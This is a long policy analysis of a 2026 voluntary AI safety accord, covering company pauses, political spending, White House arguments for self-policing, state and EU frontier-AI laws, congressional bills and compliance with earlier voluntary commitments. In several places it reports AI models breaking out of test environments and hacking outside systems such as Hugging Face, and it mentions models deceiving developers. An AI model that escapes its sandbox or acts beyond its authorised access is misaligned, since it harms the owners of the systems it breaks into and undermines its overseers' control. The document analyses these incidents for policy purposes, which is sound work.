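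More delays followed before the end of the month. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI had paused a training run because capabilities were advancing so fast that it needed more progress on alignment and monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. He also discussed GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout OpenAI halted the day before the accord.

The third delay was to the share listing. On 11 September, the same day as his first conversation with Guiducci, Altman told *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief that a listing was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not take place until 2027. Shontell (2026) also reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Altman said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development.

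These decisions are the best evidence for Altman's claim that OpenAI would act with or without an accord. They were probably expensive, because OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic and had a strong reason to release its next model quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI.

They are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough. The August pause came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, so it could only reduce the chance of a repeat. OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended, and outsiders had little way to check that the problem was gone. The listing also has another possible explanation, which is that a company whose products have been hacking outsiders may struggle to get a good price for its shares.

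We also can't tell from the pauses what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it permanently. Altman said in his September post that OpenAI need not wait for legislation, and it didn't. But he kept asking for legislation, which suggests he does not want to rely on everyone's restraint, perhaps including his own company's.

### The political money

Critics of OpenAI's leaders point to their political donations. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with backing from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. One of Leading the Future's two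 leaders was also Fairshake's spokesman.

Fairshake built a very large fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked and to reward friendly candidates in both parties. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the AI committees were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. About two-fifths of that, $21.3 million, went on one candidate, Alex Bores, running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Bores had sponsored New York State's AI safety law, and Leading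 the Future had targeted him. The $21.3 million includes spending by Public First's side, so less than that was spent against him.

Altman's own donations are smaller and less directly about AI rules. He gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Tools for Humanity, a startup he co-founded and chairs, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government. The Brockmans' $25 million went to the same committee. Such gifts may buy goodwill or access without targeting a particular bill, but they supported a president who wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

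The objection is that OpenAI asks for federal rules while its president, who signed the accord for it, funds a campaign against the people who write rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders raised the industry's election spending when he met Altman in Washington in June. The two did not agree on Sanders's main demands either.

OpenAI has replied that the company itself does not give to super PACs and that its executives donate as individuals. The distinction is important, and some press reports have blurred it by describing Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI. Sledge more precisely names the company's president and its investors. But the distinction doesn't fully answer the objection, because a lawmaker deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill will probably care more about the size of the fund than about who contributed to it.

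Altman went further in October, telling *Politico* that the industry's spending on politicians was clearly not working and that money would not improve people's view of AI. He said the industry had to solve the problems that worried people, and that many in it showed no understanding of the situation. He distanced himself from the investors behind Leading the Future, and urged those who want AI to develop as fast as possible to be a little more careful where a loss of control was at stake. He was criticizing his own colleague's project, though mostly for its results.

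He was right about the results of the midterm elections on 3 November. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost, including their biggest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival group, called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The committees' money was probably not decisive either way, because Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

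Altman posted about the midterm elections afterwards, and Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results*, thought he was struggling to make sense of them. Since October, he does not appear to have publicly filled the gaps in his proposals, such as which agency should enforce a federal framework or whether it could stop a release. The new Congress, which could write such a framework, meets in January 2027.

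## The White House case for self-policing

The Trump administration feels less urgency than Altman about deciding which agency should enforce a federal framework. It holds that companies are responsible for the safety of their own models, that the accord publicly commits them to that responsibility, and that legislation can wait. Officials have made this case mostly in remarks to reporters, posts on X and a speech in Paris, and their reasons differ.

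### The claims at the signing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Patriot Post's *Will ‘Self-Policing’ Be Sufficient for ‘Super Intelligence’?* (2026), a conservative commentary, also quotes him as saying "it really is a form of protection". The comparison to a constitution partly works, because a constitution also states general duties briefly and leaves the details for later, but courts enforce the American one.

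A moral commitment can still have some force. Six companies made the same promise on the same day, and Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have the skill to recognise each other's lapses and a commercial motive to point them out. Events in the summer offer a little support for this, since Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in. But those records were Anthropic's own, and the accord gives no company the right to inspect a rival's.

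House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested a stronger form of pressure. Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that, before the text came out, he spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short and said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel". The published text has no penalties, so the most likely consequence is legislation. If so, the companies have a reason to behave well even though nobody can fine them. But the threat depends on Congress being able to pass a bill, and Altman described Congress as deadlocked.

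At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." This is an argument from self-interest. A company that frightens people will lose customers and have more trouble finding a town that will accept its next data centre, so it has good reason to be careful without a law. But the public can reward only the safety it can see, and the companies have not promised to publish their audits.

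### Expertise and speed

A frontier developer has its models' training records, test logs and the engineers who built the safeguards, and it sees what a new model can do before anyone else. A government inspector would start with none of this. The government would also have to recruit inspectors from a small group of specialists whom the companies already pay very well. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, concludes in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that developers should be responsible for safety.

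The argument is right that the companies have the expertise, but a company can know about a danger and do nothing. OpenAI staff reportedly warned executives months before the company's models broke into outside systems. A law could also use the companies' expertise instead of replacing it, for instance by requiring each developer to explain in writing why it believes a model is safe and holding the developer accountable if the reasoning was careless.

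Speed is the other practical advantage. The accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, and within 65 days of signing, the companies had agreed on deadlines. Congress can take years to pass a bill and years more to amend it. A law passed in 2024 might have required developers to test whether their chatbots would explain how to make a nerve agent, but not whether an AI agent could escape from a test environment, which became the urgent problem two years later. Under the accord, the companies can discuss a new risk at their next meeting.

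However, Congress could avoid listing tests in a statute by writing a general duty into law and letting an agency update the details, as it does for aircraft and medicines. Voluntary terms are also as easy to loosen as to tighten, and the December change to the wording of the hacking promise required no vote.

### Liability instead of approval

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. In a mid-September post, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow it down themselves, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He objected that they also wanted the government to suspend antitrust law, as he said, "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected their call for a system of official approval, which he thought would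 override product liability.

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone. It is appealing because no official has to decide in advance which tests are sufficient. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for defects itself, and a court can later judge from the evidence whether it was careful enough. Regulatory approval can weaken that incentive, because an approved company may argue that it has done all the law could expect of it.

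This remedy fits the summer's incidents badly. OpenAI had not yet released the models that broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer using a product. It might have other grounds for a claim, but a victim has to know about a break-in before it can sue, and the companies have not promised to tell victims. The threat of damages also stops deterring a company once the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Altman has this situation in mind when he separates catastrophic risks from bounded ones.

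Constantin points out that Europe is about to make liability stricter. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But Europe will have this rule in addition to its AI law. Sacks is also closer to Altman on liability than his tone suggests, since Altman has asked for a new system of responsibility for companies whose models hack on their own.

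Sacks thinks the fears are overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News. Much of the case for waiting depends on this judgment. It makes sense to learn from break-ins before writing a law if they are the worst that can happen in the next two years and companies can repair the damage, but the lesson may come too late if a far worse accident is possible in that time.

### The American lead

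Trump's main argument is about the race with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, ABC News reported. In May he had called off signing an executive order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

The White House reasons that the country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage. It argues that complying with American rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, giving China time to catch up. The June order on voluntary vetting reflects this thinking. WTOP suggests that a review period of more than a month might have looked too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

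How much a rule would slow a company down depends on what it requires. An audit done while a company trains its next model costs money but may not delay the company, whereas a six-month wait for approval could delay it a great deal. Weak controls also cause delay, as OpenAI found when it stopped training for two weeks in August. In the same remarks on 13 September, Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot", and if so, it has room for some delay. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, put his position in the president's terms at the White House, saying that "we can win safely".

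### Regulatory capture

Vance worries about who would benefit from regulation. On 14 September, he said that companies begging for rules felt to him like a Trojan horse. Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he neither named a company nor explained what it hoped to gain. He had been clearer at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where he asked who was demanding the most aggressive regulation and answered that it was very often "the people who already have an incumbent advantage". From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI speech literally* quotes this passage with approval. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* interprets it to mean that such companies might be trying to crush future competitors.

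Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery because the regulator depends on the firms for information, hires people who have worked for them and may hope to again, and hears from them every week. The public has more at stake in total, but each person has too little at stake to attend the hearings. Over time, officials come to see the industry's problems as its established companies do, including the problem of new competitors. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares for four decades from 1938 and admitted no new major long-distance carriers in that time.

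Rules can also protect large firms even when the regulator is honest, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for firms of every size. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. That is one dollar in every 8,000 of OpenAI's annualised revenue of roughly $40 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million a year. In Paris, Vance similarly complained that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, had failed to shield small firms from crushing compliance costs, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

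### Does the argument count against Altman?

The White House case for self-policing is strongest against the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. A licence is a barrier to entry by design, and OpenAI would have been among the first to get one. The agency would also have needed advice on where to set the capability threshold, and the leading developers were the obvious source. Altman did not repeat the proposal around the time of the accord.

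Altman's request for "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" is less open to the objection that rules burden small companies. If Congress wrote the rules narrowly, they wouldn't cover a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on somebody else's model, because it doesn't train a frontier model itself. A newcomer that does train one needs so much money for chips and electricity that the cost of an audit would hardly affect its ability to compete. But today's frontier model will be ordinary in a few years, so a fixed threshold for "frontier" would gradually bring in smaller companies unless someone kept raising it.

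Audits could also protect OpenAI from new competitors if the only accepted auditors had trained at the largest companies. Those auditors might treat the large companies' methods as the standard and mark down a newcomer that did things differently. Published criteria and a choice of auditors would reduce that risk.

Altman's call for safety cases is harder to defend against Vance if a public authority judges them, because a company with hundreds of safety staff could satisfy the authority more easily than a company with five. If each developer judged its own safety case, newcomers would face no barrier, but the public would have little protection.

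Altman's proposal on hacks by models acting alone suggests that he was not trying to crush competitors. OpenAI's own models had just broken into another company, so OpenAI would have been one of the first companies the proposal burdened.

Vance's suspicion is therefore a good reason to read the details of any bill OpenAI supports, but not to go without a bill. It also applies to the accord, which Zuckerberg drafted and Huang helped to shape. Capture means that firms end up controlling their own oversight, and under self-policing they control it from the beginning. The White House does have one good answer, which is that a voluntary accord binds only its signatories and so cannot keep a new company out of the market.

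### How far the administration has moved

Vance said in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window". By spring 2026, a new frontier model had led officials to start reconsidering, according to Platformer. The order on voluntary vetting followed in June and the accord in September.

In his September remarks, Vance no longer opposed regulation as such. He wanted the country to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, and he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any regime so that it would last. His position is fairly close to that of Altman, who also wants federal rules and objects to heavy ones. The accord says its measures may one day become law, which is compatible with both positions. The two men differ over timing, since Altman was asking for a federal framework before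 the accord existed and Vance set no date for one.

Others in the administration seem to want less. On the day Vance spoke, Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. After the signing, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim of mission accomplished. In early October, before the task force had held its first official meeting, its chair, Jay Clayton, told the Wall Street Journal that it would assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

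The 3 December deadlines increased supervision, because the government was now asking for results by a set date. They did not create a legal duty, and the administration had still not proposed one. The task force has commissioned a report on model control and accountability from the president's science council, which Sacks chairs. That report may be the next sign of the administration's intentions.

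## The case for binding law now

Critics of the accord think its main fault is that it imposes no legal duty, and that Congress should impose one now, but they differ on what the law should be. Some would let the companies help draft the standards as long as a public body enforces them. Others want a regulator that can keep a model off the market, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI altogether.

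### Who writes the rules

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and now writes on technology policy for the Brookings Institution. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

In *The empty national AI policy framework*, which is about an earlier Trump policy, Wheeler argues that a government that worries about what AI will do but ignores who controls it is engaged in wishful thinking. If the government does not act, he says, accountability will stay voluntary and control will stay concentrated. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes, so either those who hold the power will write the rules or institutions that answer to the public will.

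This argument applies even if everyone acts in good faith. The staff of the company that reviews one in every hundred of its agents' test runs may sincerely believe that is enough. The accord leaves that decision to them, whereas a public standard would give it to somebody with no product to release.

Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, had also stressed that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. A company's own interest can easily diverge from the public's. When OpenAI decides how long to pause training, it bears all of the loss from falling further behind Anthropic but only part of the harm from another break-in, much of which falls on the owner of the hacked system.

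Google and Meta, which both signed the accord, donate to Brookings, as does Amazon, but Wheeler's conclusion is hardly one they would want.

The argument is stronger on why the public should set the rules than on whether Congress would set good ones. Others at Brookings have suggested ways to use the companies' knowledge without leaving them in charge. At a G7 summit in early summer 2026, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, adding governments and civil society to the process, and making the results enforceable. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) seek a middle course between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. They think only swift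 legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI.

### The campaigners' minimum

On 16 September, thirteen days before the signing, a politically broad coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies, which usually sides with conservatives, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which published the letter.

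The groups set out three demands as the least they would expect of a federal law:

- The government, and not the companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Evaluations of advanced models are compulsory, independent and transparent.
- Federal law is a floor, and states may add stricter rules of their own.

They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary steps towards openness but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

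The accord does not meet the first demand. It partly meets the second, because it promises outside audits, but a company may drop them and need not publish them. It is consistent with the third, because a voluntary agreement does not override state law. The federal bills that would do most to meet the first two demands tend to fail the third.

The letter does not address who is responsible when a model commits a crime. A reporter asked Trump about this on the day of the signing. *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump replied that the technology was no longer called AI.

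### Amodei's regulator

Dario Amodei, who signed the accord but called it only "a start", has been clearer than Altman about what should follow. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

The FAA does not let airlines carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the manufacturer has shown that the design meets published safety standards. It can also ground a type already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

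Amodei wrote that "Frontier AI models, like airplanes, should be required to go through technical testing." Coin Insider reports that his rules would cover models above a set level of computing power. Outside auditors would examine each model for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The accord's list of risks omits automated AI research, the use of AI to develop its own successors. If the auditors found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

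OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's plan, says the decisive difference between the two is that OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a deployment.

| Power | Amodei's proposal | What Altman or OpenAI has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring outside tests | Compulsory audits in four areas of risk | Compulsory outside reviews, in a bill OpenAI endorsed |
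| Blocking a release | The government may do it | The June plan gives the evaluator no such power |
| Reversing a release | The government may do it | No public request around the time of the accord |
| Judging whether a model is safe enough | The government, using outside assessments | Altman wants a credible safety case but has not said who would judge it |

Altman and Amodei therefore agree on inspection but disagree about what an inspector should be allowed to do about a bad result. Altman's call for safety cases would bring him closer to Amodei's position only if someone outside the company judged the cases.

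David Sacks has mocked Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

A more serious difficulty is that the FAA enforces detailed standards developed over decades, and nothing comparable exists for frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's milder scheme would need, including defined thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments, did not yet exist. Amodei's regulator would need all of that and more, because an agency that blocks a product worth billions has to defend its decision in court. Early on, the regulator would either approve nearly everything or rely heavily on judgement.

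However, the government is already making such judgements. After it clashed with Anthropic in June over the company's Fable and Mythos models, Axios concluded that the United States now had the power and the will to stop a frontier model from spreading, but no clear answer on who should make that decision, what evidence should trigger it or how the public would know it was justified. A statute could settle all three questions, which would help developers as well as the public. Otherwise, officials may intervene against a company without having told it what test they would apply.

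### Binding rules that already exist

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws for frontier models (SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act). All three use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to help determine which models the rules apply to, since this number is fairly easy to count and tends to rise with capability.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
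|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
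| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day before the accord. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own framework, so Wheeler's objection to the accord applies here too. But California's attorney general can already sue a company that breaks its framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whereas the accord leaves legal enforcement for later.

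SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, although Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the law as covering any loss of control. The law has a separate category, with its own conditions, for models that deceive their developers. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, so OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it. This makes OpenAI's request to extend the law to monitoring during development more significant.

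The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

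Neither state requires an outside audit, so on that point the accord promises more than American law demands.

The European rules are the strictest of the three. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to the model and have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. That is close to Amodei's power to reverse a release, though the EU does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

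Companies can show compliance with the law by following a code of practice. According to *The Week in AI Governance*, a blog post by thezvi from that time, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to the code when it appeared in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta, whose chief executive later drafted the accord, was the only company that said it would not sign at all. The law still applies to Meta, which is the practical difference between a statute and an accord.

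The penalties vary enormously. OpenAI's annualised revenue is roughly $40 billion, so a $1 million fine would equal about thirteen minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $1.2 billion. The American laws probably work more through publicity and the threat of lawsuits than through fines.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills in July, around the time of the Hugging Face disclosure. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would make government testing of the most advanced models compulsory (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at least 21 days before release. The fine would be at least $100,000 for every day a company offers a model without complying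 (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). Trump's June order had set up a similar review, but only for developers who agreed to it. Warner's bill would leave incident reporting voluntary, which makes it weaker than SB 53 on that point.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system threatened catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Because this is an emergency power, it would be used later than Amodei's tests. It also could not recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

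The Frontier Act, which OpenAI endorsed, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in full the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, would put both the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft framework that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

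The same bargain came up in the Senate. In September, negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

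Supporters of binding law therefore have a difficult choice. A federal power to block models would be far stronger than anything in SB 53, and might be worth giving up the state laws for. But if negotiators dropped the blocking power but kept the override of state laws, the country could end up with less binding law than it has now.

Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

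None of this reached a vote before the midterm elections. Early on 29 September, hours before the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were at a standstill. Cruz said he wanted to move forward and was frustrated that they had no agreement.

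Later that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill on mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the elections. The Senate never voted on the bill, so we don't know whether it had majority support.

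On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the same committee, published six principles for legislation against catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Sacks might find the House draft hard to oppose in principle, since he prefers liability to official approval.

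Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which should make Cantwell's principles more influential. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) also reports that Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee of both chambers like the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal law before 2029 will almost certainly need his consent or substantial Republican support.

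### The lawsuit and the polls

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' leaders about AI's threat to humanity.

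The defendants are all the accord's signatories except Nvidia. A judge would have to decide how safe a frontier model must be under laws that don't address the subject, so the plaintiffs seem unlikely to win. But the case shows that when legislators leave a gap, people who think they are in danger will try whatever law is available.

Public opinion favours the critics, though not all the polls measure support for a law. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll measured worry about the companies and support for slowing AI down. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, but "guardrails" is vague enough that a supporter of the accord could say the accord is one. The same poll's finding that 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies is more telling, because self-policing depends on those leaders.

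### What can start without Congress

Supporters of the accord can answer that Congress has passed nothing. The six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, before the new Congress meets. A bill introduced in January would probably take far longer to have an effect. California, where one party controls the government, needed two attempts and about twenty months to enact SB 53, because Newsom vetoed the first, stricter bill in 2024. In the meantime, an imperfect audit may find an open route to the internet that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

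Londono (2026) takes roughly this view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls the accord a positive step in many ways but accepts that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to scrap the accord, but most of its critics want to add to it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), for example, concludes that the accord can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it up. A company can hire its auditor in December and still be subject to a law the following year. Altman and Amodei both supported the accord while asking for legislation, so they evidently see no conflict between the two.

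The accord could make a law less likely. Altman expects people to point to it when a company falls short, but a senator who would rather wait can also point to it as proof that somebody is already dealing with the problem. The accord did not cause the deadlock in the Senate, since the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled before anyone signed, and Democrats still published new proposals the following week.

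Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubts that waiting will make any difference. He says technology executives pay for politicians' campaigns and write the laws that regulate their industry, and he does not think Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it". Amodei is more hopeful. He expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation" and plans to campaign for strong rules in the states and in Washington.

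## Do AI companies keep voluntary promises?

Until Congress acts, the accord has only the "social force" that Altman described to *Vanity Fair*, though he also expected it to have some power between the companies. AI companies had already made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and researchers have since checked how well they kept them. The chemical and nuclear industries have tried self-regulation for much longer.

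### The promises to Biden

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to make voluntary promises about AI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Five of the Trump accord's six signatories made these promises. The exception is xAI, which Musk had announced only nine days before the White House ceremony.

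The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies said they would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks
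- publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

This list is broader than the accord and gives the public more, including reports on each company's systems. The accord covers more of what happens inside each company, including a board committee and monitoring during training, whereas the 2023 testing promise applied to public releases.

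The companies said they intended to keep the 2023 commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. No federal law has replaced the commitments, so five of the accord's signatories are presumably still committed to publishing reports on their models.

### What the companies could show for them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text of the eight commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams. The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 decisions, and the whole team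 settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The five companies that later signed the accord averaged about 71%.

| | All 30 indicators | Testing by "red teams", who attack a model to find its flaws | Security of model weights | Public reporting | Evidence of an empowered safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
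| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% | No |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% | No |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% | No |

Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Their average was 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results section. The figures differ because one table gives Palantir full marks and the text gives it zero. Meta scored zero, but this is less damning because it was then letting anyone download the weights of its main models. Companies also scored badly, at 34%, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

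Companies had their highest average score, 92%, on marking AI-generated content, but many earned those points because they made no image or audio models. The eight that made such models still averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is unsurprising because doing so also advertises the models.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to the accord. In 2023 the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and in 2026 they promised to "empower an internal team" to check their controls. To earn the point, a company had to name its team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did so. The two kinds of team do different jobs, but the promises are very similar, and four of the five companies that signed both agreements did not show that they had kept the first one.

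### How far to trust the scores

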